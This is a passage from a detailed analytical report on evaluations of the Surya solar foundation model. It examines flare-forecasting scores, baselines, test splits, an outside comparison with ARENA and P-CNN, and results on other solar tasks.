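They then summarised each window in two ways. The maximum label is the class of the strongest flare. The cumulative label adds up all the flares, after multiplying the number that follows each letter by 1 for class C, 10 for class M and 100 for class X. Their example is a window with four flares, C2.2, M3.5, C7.7 and C5.3. Its maximum label is M3.5, and its cumulative label is

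2.2 + (10 × 3.5) + 7.7 + 5.3 = 50.2

Each class is ten times as strong as the one before, so these weights express every flare's peak flux in millionths of a watt per square metre. The cumulative label is the sum of the peak fluxes, and one strong flare can make up most of it. Hong, Yang and Aydin's *Full-disk Solar Flare Forecasting Dataset*, the project's web page for these labels, gives a sample entry for 14 February 2011 in which an X2.2 flare supplies 220 of a total of 297.1.

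The developers set the threshold for a "yes" at M1.0 for the maximum label and at 10, the value of a single M1.0 flare, for the cumulative label. The two labels can disagree when several C-class flares occur in the same window. Without its M3.5 flare, the example window would still add up to 15.2, a "yes" on the cumulative label but a "no" on the maximum label. Surya's published scores use the maximum label, which matches the usual question of whether a flare of M class or above will occur.

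The supplement to the SuryaBench paper gives the threshold for the maximum label as 0.0001 watts per square metre, which would restrict the task to X-class flares. This is probably an error, since the same passage describes the task as predicting M- or X-class flares, and the Surya paper gives the threshold as 0.00001.

### The published scores

| Score | Surya, fine-tuned | AlexNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
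| TSS | 0.436 | 0.358 | 0.018 |
| HSS | 0.522 | 0.398 | 0.028 |
| F1 | 0.561 | 0.454 | 0.055 |

Surya leads on all three scores. The paper gives a single result for each model, without error bars, the probability threshold for a "yes", or the numbers of hits and false alarms. But those numbers can be worked out, because the three scores depend on only three unknowns. Let p be the share of cases followed by a flare and q the share of "yes" forecasts. The definitions then reduce to

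HSS = 2p(1 − p) TSS / (p + q − 2pq)

F1 = 2p [q + (1 − p) TSS] / (p + q)

Solving these for p and q gives a p of 0.106 for Surya and 0.107 for AlexNet. The close values suggest that the developers scored both models on the same cases, about 11% of which had flares. ResNet50's scores fit the same share, but they are so near zero that rounding greatly affects the calculation. The next table converts the scores into approximate counts.

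| Per 1,000 forecasts, 106 of them followed by an M+ flare | Surya | AlexNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaring cases caught | 48 | 43 | 3 |
| False alarms | 18 | 39 | 13 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 73% | 52% | About 20% |

Surya caught only slightly more flaring cases than AlexNet and missed more than half of them. Its main advantage was raising fewer than half as many false alarms. Its lead is larger on HSS than on TSS because false alarms barely affect TSS when most cases are quiet.

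All three models predicted flares less often than they occurred. Surya predicted a flare in 66 cases, while flares occurred in 106. A lower threshold might have raised its TSS considerably, as it did for the official US forecasts. It might also have raised AlexNet's, perhaps by more. A fairer comparison would tune each model's threshold on separate validation data, or report the scores over a range of thresholds.

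The developers also did not compare Surya with persistence, the simplest baseline. In Camporeale and Berger's study of 1998 to 2024, persistence scored 0.46 on both TSS and HSS for M-class flares. Surya's TSS of 0.436 is slightly lower, and its HSS is slightly higher. Because the two studies cover different periods, these scores do not establish whether Surya is better than persistence. But they do show that Surya's TSS is not impressive in itself, and that the developers should have scored persistence on their own test cases.

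### The models Surya beat

AlexNet and ResNet50 are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect edges, textures and larger shapes. Researchers designed both to classify everyday photographs. AlexNet, from 2012, has eight layers. ResNet50 has 50, with shortcuts between layers that make such a deep network easier to train, and the paper that introduced its design appeared at a conference in 2016. The two designs were about 13 and nine years old when NASA and IBM released Surya.

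Roy and colleagues chose these baselines because earlier flare studies had used them, including work by the Georgia State University group that handled flares for the Surya project. A 13-year-old network can still be a valid baseline, particularly when there are few flares and a large network can easily overfit. In the SuryaBench paper, AlexNet did better than four newer networks. But neither baseline represents the best flare forecasting available in 2025.

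The baselines may also have received less data than Surya. In *Towards Coupling Full-disk and Active Region-based Flare Prediction* (2022), an AlexNet forecaster received one compressed map of the line-of-sight magnetic field, with only 256 shades of grey. Surya receives 13 channels at two times and at full resolution. Neither Roy and colleagues nor the SuryaBench supplement specifies which images the baselines received in the Surya test. If AlexNet received only a magnetic map in that test, some of Surya's lead could come from the ultraviolet images, which any network could use.

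ResNet50's result is odd. It caught about 3% of flaring cases, which is close to always predicting no flare, but the SuryaBench paper, published the same month by many of the same authors, reports a TSS of 0.261 for the same type of network.

| Model and source | TSS | HSS | F1 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Surya paper | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.454 |
| AlexNet, SuryaBench paper | 0.359 | 0.354 | 0.679 |
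| ResNet50, Surya paper | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| ResNet50, SuryaBench paper | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.627 |

Neither paper explains the difference. ResNet50's TSS of 0.018 most likely means that its training run failed or its threshold was badly wrong, so Surya's large lead over it is very weak evidence that Surya forecasts better. AlexNet's TSS is almost identical in the two papers, but its HSS is not, so the two sets of results must come from different runs, thresholds or test data.

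Surya's F1 score of 0.561 covers only flaring cases, while SuryaBench's 0.679 for AlexNet is probably the average of one F1 for flaring cases and another for quiet ones. Quiet cases are easy to forecast, so the average is much higher. Averaged the same way, Surya's score would be about 0.76, above AlexNet's. The main text of the SuryaBench paper labels its score "F1-macro", which means this average. The supplement gives only the formula for flaring cases, but with AlexNet's TSS and HSS, a score of 0.679 on that formula would require flares in nearly half of the test cases, so the main text's label is more plausible.

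Roy and colleagues also stress that Surya outperformed the other models with fewer trainable parameters. That count includes only the weights that fine-tuning changes, not the rest of Surya's 366 million parameters, which stay frozen.

The developers add that these models are proofs of concept, not optimised for operational forecasting. Better tuning might raise the scores of both Surya and AlexNet.

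### Which years the test covered

The Surya paper does not say which years were used to test the flare forecasts. *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, the Georgia State group's page for the trained classifiers, does not either, and mentions only images from 2010 to 2024. The test years are also missing from the code's front page, as reproduced in *terratorch-surya*, terrastackai's adapted version. The project has published four different ways of dividing its data, and any of them could in principle have been used for the scores.

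| Where the split appears | Test period | Overlap with Surya's pretraining images |
|---|---|---|
| Surya paper, for pretraining | 15 to 31 January, 2011–2019 | None |
| SuryaBench paper, for the images | All of 2020 | None |
| Earlier page of flare labels | October to December, 2010–2024 | Nine of the 15 years |
| Later page of flare labels | All of 2020–2024 | None |

The split in the third row, from Jinsu Hong's *Solar Flare Forecasting Labels*, an earlier version of the project's page, would be a problem because Surya's pretraining included October to December of every year from 2011 to 2019. Surya had no flare labels at that stage, but it was repeatedly trained to predict what the Sun would look like an hour later, flares included. Anything it retained from those months would improve its test score but not AlexNet's. The split also has no gap between the end of testing on 31 December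 and the start of training data on 1 January, although the SuryaBench paper recommends about two weeks. That would tend to raise all the models' scores.

The later page reserves 2020 to 2024 for testing, which fixes most of this. It puts the first two weeks of January and February, the buffer days in Surya's pretraining, in a separate file called "leaky_validation". That name reflects a stricter view of leakage than the Surya paper's, which dismissed the concern for the two January flares on those days.

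The share of flaring cases helps narrow down which split the developers used. The split cannot be 2020 alone, because that year was near solar minimum and had hardly any M+ flares. All of 2020 to 2024 is also unlikely unless the developers left out many flaring hours, because the Sun was so active from 2022 onward that well over 11% of hours should have a positive label. The labels are public, so anyone could calculate the share of positive hours in each remaining period and see which is closest to the developers' figure.

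If the test used the second half of January, it would avoid the overlap but would cover only 17 days in each of nine years, or 3,672 hours. With 11% of those hours positive, Surya would have caught only about 20 more positive hours than AlexNet. One isolated flare makes 24 hours positive, so a single event could account for that whole difference. Surya would also have had about 80 fewer hours of false alarms, which is a larger difference but could still come from a few active regions.

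### Where the 16% comes from

NASA and IBM reported a 16% improvement on this test, which does not match the published scores. Surya beat AlexNet by 22% (7.8 points) on TSS, 31% (12.4 points) on HSS and 24% (10.7 points) on F1. Terrastackai's copy of the code's front page and SpaceML's workshop guide both give 22%. The guide also calls the models Surya beat the "prior state-of-the-art", which is a generous description of AlexNet.

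IBM Research described the 16% as a gain in accuracy, and Juan Bernabe-Moreno, the IBM director responsible for the collaboration, told Engadget that it applied to forecasting whether there would be a flare in the next 24 hours. A 16% gain in accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is impossible on the published test. By the counts above, AlexNet was right about 90% of the time and Surya about 92%, and even a perfect model would be only 11% more accurate than AlexNet.

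One calculation does produce the number. The table on the code's front page lists Surya's gain over a baseline on four tasks:

- 22% for flare forecasting (TSS)
- 12% for outlining active regions
- 19% for solar wind speed
- 12% for the ultraviolet spectrum

Their average is 16%, but NASA's main announcement gives the figure in a paragraph about flare forecasting, and both NASA's behind-the-scenes article and IBM's Bernabe-Moreno applied it to the 24-hour forecasts. The match may be a coincidence, and the figure could come from an earlier, unpublished flare experiment. Neither NASA nor IBM has said where it comes from. The 22% gain in TSS is the better figure to quote because readers can check it, but they also need to know that the baseline was AlexNet.

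### Separating pretraining from everything else

Even a flawless comparison with AlexNet could not show whether pretraining helped, because the two models differ in design, size and training, and perhaps in input. Any of these differences could account for a TSS gap of 0.078. A test of pretraining would have to compare models that differ only in whether they were pretrained.

Roy and colleagues did not report flare results for the natural control, which is the same network trained from random starting weights on the same images and flare labels. Their tests of altered designs measured only the error in predicted images.

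LoRA complicates the control. It makes small corrections to frozen weights, which is pointless if the frozen weights are random. The untrained copy would have to learn all of its weights from the flare labels, while Surya learned only a small fraction of its own. A difference between them could then reflect the training method. Three versions would separate the two effects:

| Version | Starting weights | Weights trained on flares |
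|---|---|---|
| A | Pretrained | LoRA corrections and output layer |
| B | Pretrained | All |
| C | Random | All |

The gap between B and C would measure the value of pretraining, and the gap between A and B the effect of LoRA. If C scored about as well as B, the network's design and its rich input would explain Surya's lead over AlexNet, and other groups could skip the compute-intensive pretraining. If C fell to AlexNet's level or below while B stayed near 0.44, that would be strong evidence that pretraining helps. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, since the differences between versions could easily be smaller than the variation between runs.

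Repeating the test with a tenth or a quarter of the labelled flares would be even more informative. Pretraining should matter most when labels are scarce, so the gap between B and C should widen with fewer labels. The developers of Solaris, the earlier solar model, ran a control of this kind when they adapted it to a new wavelength. The nearest published equivalent for flares is Bauer and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned Surya with a full-disk model trained from scratch. That model was a different network with seven input channels instead of 13, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining either.

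## Outside researchers' test against other flare models

In October 2026, researchers outside the Surya project, Bauer and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias and other institutions, published a test of the model on flares. They fine-tuned Surya to compare it with ARENA, a flare model they had designed. They had no stake in Surya's success, but they had less reason than its developers to tune it carefully.

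### The three rivals

ARENA, short for Active Region attENtion Aggregation, looks only at active regions. An automatic catalogue lists the regions on the Sun's disk at a given moment, about seven on average. The model takes a cutout of each one in seven of Surya's 13 channels, and a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, turns each cutout into a list of 512 numbers. ARENA then combines the lists, giving more weight to some regions than to others:

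z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)]

Here hᵢ is the list for region i, and aᵢ is a score that a small learned function calculates from it. The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A final layer converts z into the probability of an M+ flare in the next 24 hours.

Unlike Surya's classifier, ARENA indicates which region a flare may come from by giving each region a weight. It was trained only on whether the Sun had produced a flare, not on which region produced it. Bauer and colleagues checked the weights against flares from 2017 whose source was known. When several regions were in view, the one with the largest weight was the source in 87% of cases, and the source was always among the top two.

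The second comparison model covers the full disk and uses the same ResNet-18 on the same seven channels. Bauer and colleagues shrank each image of the whole Sun from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 224 by 224, so one pixel covers about 8,000 kilometres at the middle of the disk instead of 435.

The third, P-CNN, comes from Francisco, Berretti and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Solar Flare Forecasting Models and New Deep Learning Approach*. They cropped out the Sun's poles, where flares are rare, and divided the rest of the image into eight square tiles. One network estimates the probability of a flare in each tile, and the highest of the eight becomes the forecast for the whole Sun. The best version uses three ultraviolet channels, at 94, 193 and 211 Å. Like ARENA, it was trained without labels for individual regions. Francisco and colleagues preferred this because standard catalogues miss about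 20% of M+ flares and assign up to 8% to the wrong region.

Bauer and colleagues copied P-CNN's scores from the 2025 paper instead of running the model themselves. They said its developers had not provided an implementation, although that paper points readers to code on the public archive Zenodo.

### The design and the scores

Surya's pretraining used images taken before 2020, so it might have memorized flares from those years. Bauer and colleagues therefore tested it only on later observations. For the comparison, they used observations from January 2020 to April 2023, the period on which P-CNN's developers had tested their model. They fine-tuned Surya on flare labels from 2010 to 2016 according to their description, but from 2010 to 2017 according to their results table.

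The researchers used one observation every two hours and left out times with no active region in view. For training, they discarded quiet examples until flaring and quiet cases were equally common, but they kept the natural mixture for testing. They counted a probability of 0.5 or more as a forecast of a flare. They do not say which output layer they gave Surya or whether they used LoRA.

| Model | TSS | HSS | F1 | Precision | Flaring cases caught | Quiet cases correct |
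|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 57% | 90% |
| P-CNN | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 82% | 76% |
| Full-disk model | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 81% | 71% |
| ARENA | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 87% | 64% |

Surya has the best HSS, F1 and precision and the worst TSS. The TSS of 0.58 listed for P-CNN should probably be 0.61. P-CNN's developers published 0.61 for the model and 0.58 for a version that uses magnetic maps, so Bauer and colleagues may have copied the number from the wrong row.

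### Why the ranking reverses

The next table applies these percentages to 1,000 observations, 160 of them followed by an M+ flare, which is close to the share in the test.

| Per 1,000 observations | Surya | P-CNN | Full-disk model | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaring cases caught | 91 | 131 | 130 | 139 |
| Flaring cases missed | 69 | 29 | 30 | 21 |
| False alarms | 84 | 202 | 244 | 302 |
| Quiet cases correct | 756 | 638 | 596 | 538 |

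ARENA catches 48 more flaring cases than Surya but raises 218 more false alarms. TSS divides the first number by 160 and the second by 840, so ARENA gains 0.30 and loses 0.26. It comes out slightly ahead:

Surya: 91/160 − 84/840 = 0.47

ARENA: 139/160 − 302/840 = 0.51

(Surya's published 0.48 differs slightly because the percentages are rounded.)

HSS compares a model's total number of correct forecasts with the number expected by chance. Surya made 847 correct forecasts, while placing its 175 alarms at random would produce about 721. ARENA made only 677 correct forecasts, while placing its 441 alarms at random would produce about 540.

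Surya: (847 − 721) / (1,000 − 721) = 0.45

ARENA: (677 − 540) / (1,000 − 540) = 0.30

Which model is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a flare than to raise a false alarm. Switching from Surya to ARENA means accepting about 4.5 extra false alarms for each extra flaring case caught. A radio operator who can easily prepare for a blackout might accept that. With 840 non-flaring and 160 flaring cases, TSS weights one miss as heavily as 5.25 false alarms, which is why it favours ARENA.

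P-CNN compares better with Surya than ARENA does. It correctly predicts 40 more flaring cases than Surya, with about three additional false alarms for each extra case. It also predicts more flaring cases than the small full-disk model, with fewer false alarms.

### The effect of the decision threshold

These results all depend on the threshold of 0.5. If a lower threshold doubled Surya's false alarms from 84 to 168 and raised the number of flaring cases it caught from 91 to 114, its TSS would rise to 0.51, level with ARENA's, but its HSS would fall to 0.39. Raising ARENA's threshold would instead cut its false alarms and probably improve its HSS.

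Balanced training also makes a network overestimate the chance of a flare when flares are less common in the test. Half of the training examples had flares, so the network should give a 50% chance when an image offers no evidence either way. In a test where only 16% of cases have flares, the real chance for such an image is 16%. Many alarms at a threshold of 0.5 are therefore for cases where a flare is possible but unlikely. Bauer and colleagues say this partly explains ARENA's many false alarms. Surya was also trained on balanced examples but raised only 175 alarms, compared with ARENA's 441, and they do not explain why.

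P-CNN's developers deliberately made it quick to raise alarms by weighting training errors on M- and X-class cases eight times as heavily as errors on C-class cases. They wanted to show that a model can have a good TSS even when most of its alarms are false. P-CNN's precision of 0.39 is therefore partly a result of that choice, and a version with different error weights might have matched Surya's precision.

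A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids the problem by plotting, at every threshold, the share of flaring cases caught against the share of quiet cases wrongly flagged. *Multimodal Flare Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Francisco, Guastavino and colleagues, 2024) explains that TSS at any threshold is the height of this curve above the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a model ranks a random flaring case above a random quiet one. Bauer and colleagues published only one point on the curve for each model, including Surya, which is too little to tell which model best separates flares from quiet periods.

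### Other limits of the comparison

Bauer and colleagues write that the comparison is not a fully controlled benchmark. The models differed in several ways besides their design:

| | Surya | ARENA and full-disk model | P-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare labels for training | Up to 2016 or 2017 | Up to 2016 or 2017 | Up to 2019 |
| Models averaged for each forecast | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Parameters | 366 million | About 11 million | About 20 million |
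| Input channels | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Averaging several models usually improves forecasts, and P-CNN's five-model average scored higher than any of its members alone. Surya was tested as a single model, which put it at a disadvantage. Bauer and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune five versions of it, and the usual way of checking each version would have used data from years already included in Surya's pretraining. However, Surya is far larger than the other models. Bauer and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20 times, which fits P-CNN, but Surya is about 32 times the size of ARENA.

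Surya's lead over P-CNN on HSS is also small, at 0.04, and comes from a single fine-tuning run. The test period contains about 14,000 two-hourly observations, but one isolated flare makes 12 consecutive observations positive. A few active regions could therefore change the models' ranking.

The choice of years matters even more. On the period it shares with Surya, ARENA scored an HSS of 0.30, compared with Surya's 0.46. ARENA's main published result is higher, at 0.45, but it covers 2017 to 2024, including the recent solar maximum, when flares were much more common. Surya might also score higher with the later years included.

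Bauer and colleagues consider the small full-disk model the fairest comparison for ARENA, since the two share a network and training data. The small model used less than a three-hundredth as many pixels per channel as Surya, and had a slightly higher TSS but a much lower HSS. Francisco and colleagues found that doubling the resolution of P-CNN's images made almost no difference to its scores. Fine detail may therefore add little to a 24-hour forecast, although Surya's low number of false alarms could mean that it helps to prevent them. Testing Surya's design on shrunken images could show whether it does.

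### Persistence over the same period

Bauer and colleagues did not test persistence, the forecast that the next day will be like the last, but Francisco and colleagues had already scored it for January 2020 to April 2023.

| | TSS | HSS | F1 | Precision | Flaring cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 57% |
| Persistence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53% |

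Surya is ahead on every score, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. The two tests did not use exactly the same cases, since Bauer and colleagues left out times with no active region and took their flares from a different catalogue. F1 is the safest score to compare because it ignores correct "no" forecasts, which probably make up most of the omitted cases. A perfect forecast would have an F1 of 1, so Surya closed only about 4% of the gap between persistence and perfection:

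(0.55 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.04

P-CNN did no better than persistence, which forecasts that recent flare activity will continue. Camporeale and Berger found the same for the official US forecasts, so this weakness is common in flare forecasting.

Surya and persistence could still be right on different days. Surya receives only images, with no list of recent flares, and in principle it could detect a dangerous region before its first flare. Persistence always misses that flare, and it always raises a false alarm on the first quiet day after a flare.

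Francisco and colleagues tested P-CNN on these changes, which made up 13% of the cases. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. P-CNN scored 0.47 when activity stayed the same from one day to the next, but only 0.08 when it changed. They concluded that such models mostly recognise whether the Sun is already active. Maps of what influenced a related version, which forecasts flares of class C and above, supported this conclusion by showing that its decisions depended mostly on bright loops of plasma.

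ARENA's mistakes fit this explanation. Many of its false alarms in 2017 came just before or after a run of correct alarms. That July, one region kept the forecast probability high for days and produced two M+ flares. The probability fell only when the region disappeared from view. ARENA had apparently learned to identify regions prone to flares without learning to predict when they would flare.

Bauer and colleagues did not separate Surya's results in this way. Separate results would be more informative than another overall score, because a warning is most valuable when the Sun has been quiet.

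Persistence also shows why a TSS from one period cannot simply stand beside a TSS from another. Over a long period, the Sun switches from quiet to flaring about as often as it switches back, so persistence has equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Let φ be the share of flaring cases and χ the share of cases in which activity changes. Francisco and colleagues show that

TSS = 1 − χ / [2φ(1 − φ)]

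If activity changes in 12% of cases, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, has a TSS of −0.06 when 6% of cases have flares and 0.43 when 12% do. Any model that struggles to predict changes will similarly score higher when flares are more common. Surya's TSS was 0.48 in this test and 0.436 in its developers' test, where flares were rarer, so the difference does not show that either team fine-tuned it better.

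### Other outside evidence

As of December 2026, the ARENA paper seems to be the only published test of Surya on flares by outside researchers. Several recent studies of other models aren't directly comparable with it because they used different data or addressed a different question.

Riggi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models*, fine-tuned general-purpose foundation models to forecast flares. Models for images and video reached a TSS of about 0.60 to 0.65 on magnetic maps of single active regions. A model for time series reached 0.74 using only the Sun's past X-ray output. These scores are not directly comparable with Surya's, because counting by region adds many quiet cases. The X-ray result still suggests that recent activity, which Surya's classifier does not receive directly, is useful for forecasting. However, Francisco and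 colleagues added flare history and X-ray measurements to their images and still did not beat persistence.

Riggi and colleagues also collected scores from earlier studies of M+ flares. Three models with a TSS between 0.65 and 0.68 had HSS values of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.68. The model with an HSS of 0.50 is a video model from Francisco and colleagues, whose test period was the same as P-CNN's. The video model scored higher than Surya on both measures, so it is a good candidate for a direct comparison.

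The gap between the two scores is even wider for *JW-Flare* (2025), which builds on a large language model that accepts images as well as text. For flares of class M5 and above, it caught 170 of 176 cases but raised 1,653 false alarms. Its TSS was 0.88 and its HSS was 0.16. It would look almost twice as good as Surya if ranked by TSS, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

A shared test dataset would remove some of these difficulties. *JW-FD_V2* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) released about two million magnetic maps of 3,083 active regions from 2011 to 2025, with each region used only for training, validation or testing. The paper contrasts this with SuryaBench, which splits its flare data by date. However, Surya could not run on the new dataset without major changes, because it contains only cutouts in a single magnetic channel.

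Outside researchers could test Surya on new flares without training any models, because the Georgia State group's page, *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, offers the fine-tuned versions of Surya and the baseline models for download. They could run the models on the same recent hours, add a persistence forecast for comparison, and publish every hit and false alarm. They would first need to find out which years the group trained on, and then download roughly five terabytes of images for each year they tested.

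## Evidence from other solar tasks

Roy and colleagues write that Surya's design and performance suggest it can "learn the underlying physics behind solar evolution", which is a broader claim than skill at forecasting flares. A model that had learned something general about the Sun should also help with tasks unrelated to flares. The developers fine-tuned Surya for three of these: outlining active regions, estimating the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum and forecasting the solar wind. The first two concern the Sun at the time of the image, so only the solar wind task is a forecast.

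### Outlining active regions

In this task, the model marks every pixel that belongs to an active region with a polarity inversion line, where the magnetic field changes direction. An automatic procedure produced the correct answers from HMI's line-of-sight magnetic maps. It finds areas where the field is stronger than 50 gauss in either direction, discards any smaller than 100 pixels and expands the rest slightly. It then places an inversion line where expanded areas with opposite field directions overlap.

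The main score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels marked in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. Surya scored 0.768, and a U-Net, a standard type of network for outlining objects, scored 0.688. On the Dice coefficient, a related measure of overlap, Surya scored 0.853 and the U-Net 0.801.

Surya produced clearly better outlines, but this is weak evidence that it learned solar physics. A network can score well by imitating the fixed procedure that made the reference outlines, and that procedure uses a single magnetic map, which is also one of Surya's 13 input channels. The outlines could still help flare forecasters, because strong, sheared inversion lines often precede eruptions.

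### Estimating the ultraviolet spectrum

The Sun's extreme ultraviolet light heats Earth's upper atmosphere, which increases the drag on satellites. Surya had to estimate the brightness of this light at 1,343 wavelengths between 5 and 35 nanometres, using only the images. SDO's EVE instrument supplied the correct values. Roy and colleagues compared Surya with AlexNet and ResNet50, the baselines from their flare test, and with the Flare Irradiance Spectral Model (FISM), which they describe as the current operational model.

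| Model | Average percentage error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Surya | 1.48% | 0.000126 |
| FISM | 1.5% | 0.00031 |
| AlexNet | 1.68% | 0.000131 |
| ResNet50 | 8.86% | 0.00304 |

Surya and FISM are practically tied on percentage error, since the FISM figure is rounded to one decimal place. This is still a good result for Surya, because FISM uses three instruments and three other indicators of solar activity, including the Sun's radio emission, while Surya needs only AIA and HMI images once fine-tuned.

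Surya's mean squared error is about 2.5 times lower than FISM's. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that Surya is more accurate during extreme events such as large flares, because squaring gives large errors more weight. But AlexNet, which had no solar pretraining, has almost the same mean squared error, so most of the advantage over FISM does not depend on anything specific to Surya.

Seven of Surya's eight AIA channels record light within the range of wavelengths that the model has to estimate, so their total brightness is a strong clue to the answer. Surya still has to estimate the light at the many wavelengths between those channels.

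### Forecasting the solar wind

The developers used Surya to predict the speed of the solar wind near Earth four days after an image was taken, because that is a typical travel time for the wind. Fast wind comes mainly from coronal holes, regions of low density that look dark in ultraviolet images, so a network can learn to associate a large hole facing Earth with fast wind some days later.

A fixed interval makes forecasting the solar wind harder, because a good forecast has to allow for the Sun's rotation between the image and the wind's departure. Wind moving at 800 kilometres per second travels from the Sun to Earth in just over two days. If it arrives on the fourth day, it left the Sun almost two days after the image, and by then the Sun had turned about 24 degrees.

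Surya's root mean squared error in forecasting solar wind speed was 75.9 kilometres per second, compared with 93.8 for ResNet50 and 118.6 for AlexNet. Speeds in the dataset range from about 240 to 880 kilometres per second. Surya also needed fewer training steps, at 10,000, compared with 20,000 for ResNet50 and 18,000 for AlexNet. The developers also listed errors that other researchers had published for their own models.

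| Forecast | Uses earlier wind speeds | Error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronal hole features and wind speed | Yes | 61 to 71 |
| SDO images and wind speed | Yes | 68.6 |
| Surya | No | 75.9 |
| Neural network using 193 Å images | No | 84.3 |
| Same speed as 27 days earlier | Yes | 89 |
| Physical model using magnetic maps | No | 99.5 |
| Simple formula using coronal holes | No | 108.2 |

The 27-day rule works because one solar rotation brings the same coronal holes back to face Earth. AlexNet and ResNet50 had larger errors than this rule, so Surya's lead over them is weak evidence of its skill. Its lead over the rule and the 193 Å network is more impressive.

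Roy and colleagues warn against reading too much into the table, because the models were tested on different periods and every model has a smaller error when the wind is steady. They also list physical simulations with errors of 47 to 85, but these were tested on selected solar rotations, with the settings adjusted for each one.

Roy and colleagues call it unfair to compare Surya with models that use earlier wind speeds. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a model learns from images, but a forecaster always has the latest wind speed and would choose the model with the smallest error. Adding recent wind speeds to Surya's input would show whether its images add anything to the data the rival models already use.

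### How much pretraining contributed

Surya beat the developers' own baselines on all three tasks, as it did on flares. The results suggest that one pretrained model is a good starting point for several kinds of solar work. But, as with flares, Roy and colleagues did not test an untrained copy of the network, so the results do not show how much pretraining helped.

Results from another model provide some evidence that solar pretraining can help. In *Contrastive Heliophysical Image Pretraining for Solar Dynamics Observatory Records*, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a family of networks called SolarCHIP to match AIA and HMI images taken at the same moment. They tested the networks on translating between channels and on classifying flares from full-disk images. They report consistent gains over networks pretrained on everyday photographs and over networks built for a single task, especially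 when labelled data were scarce. SolarCHIP was trained differently from Surya and used images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so its gains do not show that Surya's training method helps.

### Translating helium images

In their October 2026 helium study, Marena and colleagues gave Surya a kind of image it had never received, infrared images of the Sun at 10830 Å, a wavelength that helium absorbs. Ground-based telescopes took such images long before SDO's launch in 2010. Radiation from the corona affects how much of this light the helium absorbs, so the images carry indirect information about the corona. If a model could translate them into SDO's ultraviolet channels, scientists could compare the Sun in those earlier years with the Sun today. Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo, who led Surya's science team, was one of the researchers.

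A small added network converts the single helium image into the 13 channels that Surya takes as input. The researchers had no image from an hour earlier, so they used the same image for both time slots, which gave Surya no information about motion. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Surya for each of three ultraviolet channels and a fourth copy to map coronal holes. They trained on images from January to October of each year from 2010 to 2015 and tested on 57 images from December 2012, 2013 and 2014.

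| Channel | Correlation with the real image | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 193 Å | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| 304 Å | 0.840 | 0.532 |
| 94 Å | 0.820 | 0.281 |

Both scores are 1 for a perfect copy. Correlation depends mostly on whether bright and dark areas are in the right places, while structural similarity also depends on local detail. The translated images therefore reproduce the broad layout of the Sun in all three channels, but they reproduce fine structure much less reliably, particularly at 94 Å, where flares show up best. The coronal hole maps had an IoU of 0.436 against outlines from an automatic catalogue.

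The study provides little evidence about flares because the researchers cut off the brightest 1% of values in every image before training. This removed much of the contrast between a flare and its surroundings.

It also leaves the value of pretraining open, because Marena and colleagues had no untrained copy for comparison. The test dates, December 2012 to 2014, fall within Surya's pretraining period, so Surya had already trained on SDO images from those weeks. The helium images were new to it, but the ultraviolet images it had to produce may not have been. Surya could therefore outperform an untrained copy partly through memorisation.

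Dates before SDO's launch avoid this problem. The researchers compared translated 304 Å images with real ones from an older spacecraft, SOHO, on three days in 2005 and 2007. The average correlation was 0.65, or 0.71 after a second network sharpened the images. SOHO's camera responds differently to light, which probably lowers both figures. Three days are also too few to measure accuracy well.

### Whether Surya learned physics

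Roy and colleagues conclude that Surya is not just memorising and that what it has learned is "to some extent, physics-aware". They base this mainly on image prediction, citing the close match in total brightness during the January 2015 flare and the gains from rollout tuning.

Surya's low errors on validation images suggest that it did more than memorise its training data. But a network can learn regular patterns, such as the Sun's rotation, without learning the laws behind them, just as people can predict tides from old tide tables without knowing about gravity. The difference matters most for rare events, because a model that relies on familiar patterns may fail when an active region behaves unusually.

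A better test would examine whether the predictions obey physical rules. In *Machine Learning Applications in the Solar Interior and Atmosphere*, Upendran and Díaz Baso (2026) consider "physical self-consistency" more important than accuracy on test data for networks that look for signs of new active regions. Vishal Upendran also co-wrote the Surya paper. The two give the example of a network that learned to recognise magnetic maps taken shortly before a region emerged. When researchers checked which parts of the maps had influenced it, they found small pairs of opposite magnetic polarity, as the theory of rising magnetic fields predicts.

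Similar checks are possible for Surya. It predicts the three components of the magnetic field and, separately, the line-of-sight field, and these should agree. The amount of magnetic field in a predicted map should also change at a realistic rate. Surya could fail this second check because its predictions are blurred. Blurring averages small, neighbouring patches of opposite polarity towards zero, so magnetic field disappears from the map for no physical reason. Roy and colleagues do not report these checks. Their evidence supports the claim that Surya learned useful patterns, but the claim that it learned physics remains largely untested.

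### Predicting new active regions

Forecasting where an active region will emerge is the task closest to predicting an eruption before it begins. Flare forecasters normally have to wait until a region is visible. The introduction to the Surya paper lists emergence forecasting among its demonstrated applications, but the paper gives no result for it.

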